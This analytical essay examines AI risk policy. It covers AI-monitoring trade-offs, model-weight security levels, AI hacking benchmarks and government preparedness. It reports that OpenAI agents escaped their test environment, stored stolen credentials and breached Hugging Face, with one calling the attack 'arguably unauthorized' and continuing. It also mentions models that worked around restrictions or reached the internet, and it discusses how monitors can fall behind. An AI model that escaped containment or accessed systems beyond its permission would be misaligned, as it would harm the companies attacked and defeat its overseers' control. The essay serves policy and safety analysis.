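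Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failures to act seem more serious. Staff had already traced an alarm to the tests and let the tests continue, so better detection would not have helped in that case.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had evidence about the attack that the other needed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up OpenAI's software service and the same outside account.

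OpenAI had been monitoring reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The agents often wrote down exactly what they were doing, and one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

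The replay was an easy test because OpenAI had used its findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A new kind of incident, involving a model that writes less down, would be harder to catch. The replay also can't show whether staff would have stopped the tests.

OpenAI now requires reasoning-based monitoring whenever an Astra-class model uses tools, and in all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its technical report, the company eventually aims to cover every workload that connects a model to tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

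A response within an hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. Faster agents would leave less time, and OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown. Business Today reports that in September OpenAI's monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag another training run that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

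### When monitoring makes a release riskier

If a company would use a model in the same way with or without monitoring, monitoring can only reduce the danger, apart from the resources it takes. But monitoring may also lead a company to use or release a model it would otherwise hold back. OpenAI included monitoring among the safeguards that made Astra acceptable to release. Earlier in 2026, the company suspended internal use of a long-running model that had worked around its restrictions. It restored limited access after adding monitoring and improving the model's training (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

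Suppose using a model without monitoring carries a hazard h, and a company with no monitoring would wait to use the model with probability w. The expected hazard without monitoring is then (1 − w)h. With monitoring, the company uses the model right away and the monitors prevent a share q of the harm, so the hazard is (1 − q)h. Monitoring lowers the immediate hazard only if q is greater than w. If there is a 30 percent chance that the company would otherwise have waited, the monitors have to prevent more than 30 percent of the harm.

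On a fixed curve, a system that prevents 90 percent of the harm today keeps doing so without further effort. On a proportional curve, it does so if the company's effort keeps pace with capability. In both cases, monitoring adds danger only if the company would almost certainly have waited. If the requirement is convex and the effort merely keeps pace, the monitors fall behind. Suppose they lose 200 Elo points to the monitored model with each generation:

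| Generation | Share of harm prevented | Effect if w = 30% | Effect if w = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 90% | Safer | Safer |
| Next | 74% | Safer | Safer |
| Third | 47% | Safer | Riskier |
| Fourth | 22% | Riskier | Riskier |

A company that noticed this decline could stop relying on its monitors. The danger is greatest when the company still believes the figure is 90 percent, perhaps because it tests the monitors mainly on old incidents.

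OpenAI replies to such worries that monitoring is only one layer of protection and that alignment is the primary safeguard. It says its goal is for future models never to trigger the monitors. Better alignment lowers h, which reduces any harm from a premature release. But h appears on both sides of the comparison, so lowering it doesn't change whether monitoring makes the release safer or riskier.

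Monitoring also produces knowledge, which can offset the risk a release adds. OpenAI turned the long-running model's failures into new evaluations and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. If a release added 0.01 to the cumulative hazard of 1.386 in Gan's baseline, the resulting evidence would have to reduce later hazard by only about 0.7 percent to make up for it. The evidence also comes from real work, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested.

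However, monitors that fall behind flag less and less, and a planner could wrongly conclude from this that safety requirements aren't growing. That was the more serious error in the earlier calculation for evaluations.

OpenAI's random 5 percent sample offers a partial check. If reviewers find 10 serious cases in it, the probes have probably missed about 200, not counting any that the reviewers also missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks and audits of current traffic among its tests. Having each new generation of models attempt the same kinds of simulated attack against the same monitors would show more directly whether the safety requirement is growing.

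Monitoring agents is therefore a fragile bet. It is a good one as long as monitors still catch most violations and companies don't relax other safeguards because they have monitors. Incident reporting is closer to being sign-robust, because it gives a company much less reason to release a model early. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the July attack.

Reporting still depends on companies being willing to look and to tell others what they find. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR also admits that, in making judgement calls while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

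## Security of model weights and infrastructure

Monitoring helps a company control models on its own computers, but not stolen copies. A thief can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring, and a rival developer with a stolen frontier model no longer has to catch up.

Companies have to protect their *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. They also have to protect their *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how behind their models, and the computers and networks their models run on, partly from the models themselves. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents got out through a flawed internal service.

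Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 ways of obtaining them and points out that they aren't stored in a single file. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal some of them.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave a data centre slows their theft. If the weights fill 1 terabyte and the outgoing connections carry at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying them over the network takes about 100 days, however skilled the thief is. Such a limit could protect many generations of models, as long as nobody bypasses it or walks out with a disk. It would not stop someone from leaking an insight that fits in one sentence.

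### Levels defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, SL1 means defending against amateurs, SL3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. The study also identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

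Because each level is defined by the attackers a company can stop rather than by a set of safeguards, staying at the same level takes more work as attackers improve. If AI gives a criminal gang skills that only spy agencies used to have, a company at SL3 has to strengthen its defences to stay at SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help weaker attackers in this way. A level above SL5 may also be needed, since a state that expected superintelligence soon might put more effort into one theft than it ever has before.

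The main progress since 2024 has been in drafting standards and plans, not in implementing them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to reach that level while keeping companies productive and the country competitive. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SL5 would cost. Companies don't say publicly which level they have reached, according to *Security*, and some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops.

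### How quickly attackers are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, much like METR's but for an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends.

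Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This estimate and AISI's probably both understate what the models can do. Lyptus found that one model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could process five times as much text. AISI also limits the amount of text, because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

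AISI's *cyber ranges* are a harder test. These are simulated networks that a model has to take over in many steps, starting from a foothold inside.

| Range | Difficulty | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, about 20 hours for an expert; weak defences | Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | No model had solved it before Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
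| Zero Energy | Stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

The Zero Energy result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December. The range took five months to build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in September.

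AISI calls the result a lower bound on what these models can do. But the simulated company had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show how the models would do against an organisation that actively defends itself. The result does show that the danger can rise abruptly, because GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at Zero Energy gave no warning of what the next models could do.

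None of this measures how much security an AI company needs. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of general software tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, so their hacking skill seems to have grown roughly in step with their coding skill. If defences had to improve as fast as attackers' skill, this would suggest that security requirements grow in proportion to AI capabilities, but nobody knows whether defences have to improve that fast. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix holes before anyone exploits them.

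At least one old security practice is no longer adequate, evidently because AI has raised the requirement. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update, which made more sense when only scarce experts could turn a fix into an attack. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

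A company may find it harder to contain its own AI agents than to keep out attackers. An outside attacker usually has to use an older model or get around the safeguards on a newer one, whereas an internal agent may be the newest model, with some of its safeguards turned off for a test.

### How security lengthens the lead

Pauses, compute floors and caps all use up a developer's lead over its rivals, so a longer lead leaves more time for them. In Gan's two-country model, the follower progresses through its own research and through *diffusion*, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has learned. In the baseline, diffusion closes a fixed 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

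Gan derives the 81 percent, which nobody has measured, from the AI Futures Project's judgements about the follower's lag (about six months) and catch-up time (about 12 months). Copying slows as the gap closes, so a catch-up time this much longer than the lag implies that the follower mostly copies. In a simpler version of the calculation, diffusion provides 94 percent of progress if the gap is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

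Let G be the capability gap when the leader halts, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the simpler version, where a stays constant, the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Gan's Proposition 5 shows how small changes affect T, the follower's catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 1 percent lengthens T by 1 percent of the difference between T and the follower's original lag. Cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent lengthens T by 1 percent of that lag. If T is 12 months and the lag is six, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months to T.

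The next table gives larger changes in the full model, where compute keeps growing. The last two columns show the probability of catastrophe from either country, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes.

| Change | Catch-up time | Leader still pauses for 12 months | Leader pauses as long as it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
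| Follower's own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion lowers the probability by 11.2 points, but 6.9 of those points depend on the leader using the extra time to pause longer. Gan doesn't model what halving diffusion would cost or whether anyone could do it. Even if perfect security stopped diffusion completely, the follower's own research would still bring it level with the leader after about 20 months, according to Gan's formulas.

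A longer lead is useful because the developer can decide later whether to use it. On a fixed curve, a developer that has already met the requirement needs no delay, and the main safety benefit of security is keeping the model away from people who would misuse it. On a proportional or convex curve, the developer may need every month it has. If it used 2.9 extra months entirely for safety research at baseline productivity, it would gain 0.68 units of safety knowledge, enough to halve every later hazard. That would be valuable on a moderately rising curve but far too little on a steeply convex one. Leaving aside what security costs, having extra time can't make a developer worse off on any of these curves if it waits only when waiting helps.

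### Open models limit what security can protect

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so rivals can get fairly recent weights without stealing them. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If an equally good open model will appear in four months, protecting today's closed model from theft delays rivals by only about four months.

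The gap between open and closed models depends on what researchers measure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for models released earlier in 2025. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking but one from December 2025 overall. In October, Epoch put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. The gap could widen if open models don't reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI doesn't know whether they will.

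A comparison posted on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, argues that public benchmarks understate how far behind open models are by almost a factor of two. For example, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws in Z.ai's own tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), yet Epoch places it six to seven months behind.

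Even a four-month delay would matter in a fast takeoff. It is a third of the lead in Gan's scenario, and a laboratory at full speed crosses the last three quarters of the capability range in seven months. The delay also gives defenders time to fix security holes using the strongest closed models. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

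Companies might also stop releasing their strongest models openly. Axios reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, although Epoch was counting it as an open model by October.

A more serious objection is that followers may depend less on copying than Gan assumes. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for that model's strength is that Z.ai is very good at what it does. If diffusion provides only 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, and the follower is still six months behind, it catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12. By Proposition 5, a 10 percent cut in diffusion then adds less than 0.2 months to the catch-up time. If the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, restricting diffusion does not slow it at all.

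A follower can also copy without theft, by reading published papers, hiring people who know the methods, or training its models on a stronger model's answers. Securing the weights stops none of this, so halving diffusion would take much more than a secure data centre.

### What secrecy costs

Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on whether developers can understand what models are doing, requires access to a model's weights. If only employees can get that access, fewer people can check a company's claims. A company could instead let outsiders work inside its secure buildings, as OpenAI did with METR, but that takes time and depends on the company's permission.

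Secrecy also keeps safety knowledge from rivals, whose models may be just as dangerous. Gan examines the case where each country's danger lasts until it has finished its own takeoff. If the leader pauses for as long as it can, the probability of catastrophe is 94 percent when the follower relies on its own weaker safety research, and 47 percent when it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This 47-point difference is much larger than the 11-point difference from halving diffusion, though the two figures depend on different assumptions about how the danger ends.

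A company can publish its safety results and keep its capability insights secret. This works for a result such as a new test for deception, if the test doesn't reveal how to build a stronger model. It is harder when the same research produces both safety results and capability insights. Still, a company probably gives up too much if it keeps all its research secret because some of it is hard to separate.

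Strict security also slows a laboratory's own staff. Suppose a laboratory that uses its whole lead finishes after 30 months without extra security, and after 32.9 months with security that halves diffusion. If the extra security slows its safety research by more than about 9 percent throughout, the laboratory ends up with less safety knowledge despite the extra time. Security measures that reduce diffusion less would have to slow research less to be worthwhile.

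Secrecy can also hinder agreements between countries. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who sees enough to confirm a pause might also learn insights worth stealing. But slower diffusion gives the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats, so security could help such an agreement as long as inspectors can still do their work.

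### Will the extra time go to safety?

A company may use a longer lead to build stronger models or win more customers, in which case security does little to reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race, and it would be 75 percent if the leader raced with no follower. Security can therefore reduce the risk by no more than about 5 percentage points if the leader never slows down.

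Like monitoring, security could raise the risk if it leads a company to go ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back, because protecting a model from theft doesn't make it less likely to act against its developer.

But a short lead is also one of the main reasons companies give for not slowing down. Under its revised policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it has no significant lead, so a longer lead would make the remaining promise more likely to apply. A government could strengthen this effect by helping with security only if the company commits to how it will use its lead time.

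### Starting before the curve is known

Companies can change some security rules, such as who may see which documents, in a day, but a secure data centre takes years to build. The updated *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead.

If a company waited for Gan's 18-month takeoff period to begin and then needed 30 months to build its defences, it would finish a year after the final model arrived. Even if it used a full year's lead to delay that model, the defences would be ready only as the model arrived. Evidence about the requirement curve that appears during takeoff would therefore come too late to help the company decide when to start building.

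It makes sense to start on the slow parts of security now and leave the rules that most hinder research until there is more evidence that they are needed. If the requirement turns out to be fixed, the early spending won't all be wasted, because companies also have commercial reasons to protect their algorithmic insights. Done in this order, security is close to sign-robust. Its net effect could still turn negative on any curve if it slows safety research too much, keeps useful safety results from rivals, or encourages a company to build something it can't control.

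## Governance capacity built before it is needed

Like secure data centres, competent regulators take years to build. A government that learns during takeoff that the safety requirement is convex would need staff who understand the models, a legal right to the companies' information, and auditors who can check it. It would also need legal powers to act and emergency plans that officials have already practised. Together these make up its *governance capacity*.

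A government with the power to order a company to withdraw a model may never use it, and on a fixed curve it may never have a reason to. A compute floor or a pause, by contrast, burdens customers or developers as soon as it takes effect. Building capacity takes public money and staff time, but it lets the government wait for better evidence before deciding on strict rules.

### What an unused power is worth

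*Option value* is what it is worth to be able to act later, if later evidence calls for it. Suppose that capacity costs 1 now. With a probability of one third, the requirement turns out to be convex, and timely action is then worth 12. On the other two curves, the government doesn't need to act. If the capacity works when needed with probability r, its net value is:

(1/3) × 12 × r − 1 = 4r − 1

This is positive once r exceeds one quarter. A perfectly reliable government, with r = 1, gains 3.

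Suppose the government instead imposes strict rules at once. It gains 12 on the convex curve but loses 6 on each of the others, where the rules hold back useful technology for no reason, so the average is zero. Building capacity does better because the government can leave out the rules when they would do harm.

The threshold for r depends on how likely the convex curve is. r has to exceed 83 percent if that probability is 10 percent, but only 14 percent if it is 60 percent.

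Strictly speaking, capacity is a fragile bet in this example, since it loses 1 on the fixed and proportional curves. The earlier payoff table was based on the assumption that capacity helps on every curve. That could be true if the same staff also deal with ordinary problems such as AI-assisted fraud, or talk a nervous government out of rules it doesn't need. If these uses are worth more than 1, capacity is sign-robust. If they aren't, the government can't lose more than it spent, as long as it doesn't misuse its powers.

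### Slow legislatures and captured regulators

Capacity works only if the government notices the danger, decides in time and chooses a response that helps. Suppose the government has an 80 percent chance of noticing, and its response has an 80 percent chance of helping. If a decision is equally likely in every month and takes T months on average, the chance of getting one within W months of the warning is 1 − e^(−W/T). The table shows r and the net value for two lengths of warning.

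| Who decides | Average time | Six months' warning | Three months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature that must pass a new law | 18 months | r = 0.18, value −0.27 | r = 0.10, value −0.61 |
| Agency that already has the power | 2 months | r = 0.61, value +1.43 | r = 0.50, value +0.99 |
| The same agency, which industry pressure stops half the time | 2 months | r = 0.30, value +0.22 | r = 0.25, value −0.01 |

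These numbers are invented, but three months is about how long Gan's laboratory takes to cross the upper half of the capability range at full speed. An average of 18 months may also be too low for the US Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026).

The last row describes a *captured* regulator, one that serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture, like broken promises to limit risk, is probably most likely on a convex curve, so a regulator's independence in quiet years may be weak evidence of the value of r when r matters most.

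### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI propose radical optionality, a strategy in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they would need to regulate well later. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years as deeply as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to handle them, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that building the capacity for it takes years.

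Winter and Bullock reject two alternatives, leaving everything to the market and setting strict rules now. They argue that a pure market approach ignores the technology's likely military uses, and note that nobody would want a free market in nuclear weapons. Strict rules would depend on predictions that governments make badly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition quickly, whereas changing the statute would have taken another bill.

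Most of their recommendations would give the government more information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive matters privately to a federal agency. They consider this a very light burden. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Auditors would check whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without fear of retaliation, even if nobody has broken a law. For example, releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills without warning would probably have been legal.

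They consider hiring the most important part. Private salaries can be many times higher than public ones, so they suggest a reserve corps of outside experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They would also give CAISI, the US body that evaluates models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart, AISI, gets roughly ten times as much funding. Until there is a federal framework, they oppose barring states from regulating AI. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states from doing so for up to ten years.

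Better information and staff raise the chances of noticing danger and responding well, but they don't make a legislature faster. If both chances rise from 80 to 95 percent and the government still needs a new law, r reaches only 0.26 with six months' warning, which barely breaks even. The recommendation that would help most with speed, a smaller part of the essay, is for legislators to pass *if-then* rules now that take effect only when a defined trigger occurs. This works best if they can describe the danger in advance, which is hard for the reasons Winter and Bullock themselves give.

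They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on capacity. Even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being wasted, they say, the remaining 5 percent would justify it a thousand times over. That implies a benefit 20,000 times the cost. In the example above the benefit is only 12 times the cost, so a 5 percent chance of getting it does not justify the cost. Their multiple could be right for a cheap measure that helps prevent a catastrophe. But governance capacity is limited more by people than by money. The people a government most needs are scarce, and some would otherwise be doing safety research.

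### A registry of emergency plans

Organisations besides government agencies would have to act in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies plan mostly for prevention. Their policies set out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability, but hardly any of the organisations involved know what the others would do if prevention failed. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself any further. It isn't obvious who should act first in that case, or what cloud providers and governments should do.

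His remedy is a *Scenario Response Registry*, which a public authority would run. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. The public could see the scenarios, but the plans could stay restricted.

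Companies with better plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and a company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The simplest version needs only scenarios, regular exercises, willing participants and a body to review the plans.

Other fields have similar arrangements. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence about the same attack and took days to connect it. Agreed contacts and a standard form for sharing evidence might have saved some of that time.

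Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail. The library might leave out the scenario that happens, companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and the plans might make everyone feel safer than they are. Regular drills would help with the second problem, since a company that can't carry out its plan in practice sessions is unlikely to manage it in a crisis.

### What uncertainty does to cooperation

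Mengesha supports his case with experiments on groups that have to contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster. In the original study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students told each other how many chips they meant to buy, but these pledges weren't binding.

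| What players knew about the threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation breaks down suddenly because a player gains by holding back once the range passes a certain width. If the others are buying enough to reach the top of the range, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, the price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back. When the range is 10 chips wide, leaving out that chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50. When the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player gains by holding back. In theory, the dividing line is 15/0.95, or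 about 15.8 chips, and the students' behaviour differed on either side of it much as predicted.

The experiments support Mengesha's claim that uncertainty about a threshold's location makes cooperation collapse, but not the claim that uncertainty about its consequences does the same. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be.

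For AI, not knowing the requirement curve is uncertainty about location. The three curves in the opening section differ by 12 units of effort at C = 4 and by 60 at C = 8, so the uncertainty grows as systems improve. Laboratories that want to do their share could then act like the students and deliver less safety work than they promised.

But how much uncertainty cooperation can survive also depends on the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €60 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory survive a range of up to 63 chips. An AI catastrophe would be a far larger loss than any safety budget, so laboratories might cooperate under much wider uncertainty than the students did. That requires each laboratory to believe in the danger and care about all of it, whereas the laboratories in Gan's racing model consider only their own share. The theory also assumes a sharp threshold. If safety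 effort reduces risk gradually, there may be no point at which holding back suddenly becomes dangerous, and laboratories are tempted from the start to leave the work to others.

The students knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but nobody knows the probabilities for how fast safety requirements will grow. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they also don't know the probabilities, while others find no significant effect.

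Better information can arrive too late to restore cooperation fully. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups of six contributed money toward a threshold over ten rounds. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 percent contributed $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower. A range of $84 to $156 raised the share to 40 percent, and a range of $108 to $132 raised it to 70 percent. With only ten groups in each condition, even the larger improvement could have been chance, although contributions rose significantly after the $108 to $132 warning. An evaluation might therefore do little for cooperation unless it greatly reduces uncertainty about how fast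 safety requirements grow.

These results weaken the case for a purely voluntary registry. Its plans would resemble the students' pledges, which didn't protect the groups that faced a wide range. Mengesha thinks actors fail to cooperate because they don't know how others will respond, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, a player gains by holding back even when sure that everyone else will contribute. The bonds may therefore matter more than the plans. A fine of just over €0.20 for each missing chip would make holding back unprofitable with a range of 140 to 160, but the fine would have to exceed €0.80 with a range of 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg also recommend enforcement where uncertainty is large, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

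### What governments could do in 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator powers before an emergency. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a whistleblower channel, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of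 AI Act transparency rules*.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can then do its own evaluation of a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests.

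If requirements rose steeply, the Commission could act without waiting for a new law, so it is closer to the agency in the table than to the legislature, but it might still be slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November, almost four months after its powers began, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A regulator may move faster in an emergency than in its first few months, but at this pace even three months' warning would be too short. Withdrawing a model from the European market also wouldn't stop an American company from using it at home to build the next one.

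California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Under a convex requirement, such laws could help outsiders notice that a company's plan no longer matches its models, but would do much less to stop the company. Winter and Bullock think states generally lack the staff and secure systems to handle more sensitive reports, and regard state transparency laws as a second-best substitute for federal ones. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports that someone has broken a rule.

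An audit requirement would add a check on whether published plans are true. The voluntary White House accord includes a promise of audits, which companies could easily keep if safety requirements stayed fixed. If the requirements grew at an increasing rate, an honest auditor would soon start to report that safety work was falling behind. The accord gives the government no power to act on such a report, so someone else would need the authority to respond.

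### Objections to building capacity early

A government with new powers may use them too soon. Winter and Bullock answer this worry by saying that elected bodies should supervise the regulators. They add that most of their measures gather information and don't let anyone ban anything. To include the worry in the example, suppose that having capacity adds a probability m of strict rules on the fixed and proportional curves, where they do 6 units of harm. The net value becomes 4(r − m) − 1. For the agency with r = 0.61, capacity is still worthwhile if m is below 0.36.

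Capacity might even make premature rules less likely. An uninformed government frightened by an accident could easily impose something worse than an informed one would, and in that case m is negative. This seems plausible for expert staff and reporting rules. It is less convincing for the power to shut models down, which a frightened government could use immediately.

Deliberate misuse is harder to address. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposal because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic, over positions the company had taken in a contract negotiation. A government might also want such powers in a real emergency, so leaving them out makes abuse less likely but lowers r on the curve where speed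 matters most. A legislature could instead grant a narrow power in advance, with a defined trigger, an expiry date and quick court review. That would reduce the danger of abuse, though a government could still falsely claim that the trigger had occurred.

Capture is a problem for the registry as well as for regulators. Mengesha warns that companies could push for a narrow list of scenarios and officials for a wide one, to expand their own authority. Rotating the panel's members makes it harder for either side to control the list. But rotation doesn't help much if most qualified people have worked for the same few companies and expect to do so again, which is another reason to pay public experts well.

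If the requirement turns out to be fixed, the powers may never be used. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled. The waste could also exceed the one unit in the example, because experts leave and plans go out of date. Mengesha expects warning systems to decay into occasional check-ins without continued funding. If capacity costs 0.25 a year to maintain and the danger arrives after ten years, the total is 2.5 and r has to exceed 0.63, slightly more than even the fast agency achieves. A government that expects a long wait would do better to keep a small expert staff and its legal powers, which cost little to maintain, and expand the rest when the first warning signs appear.
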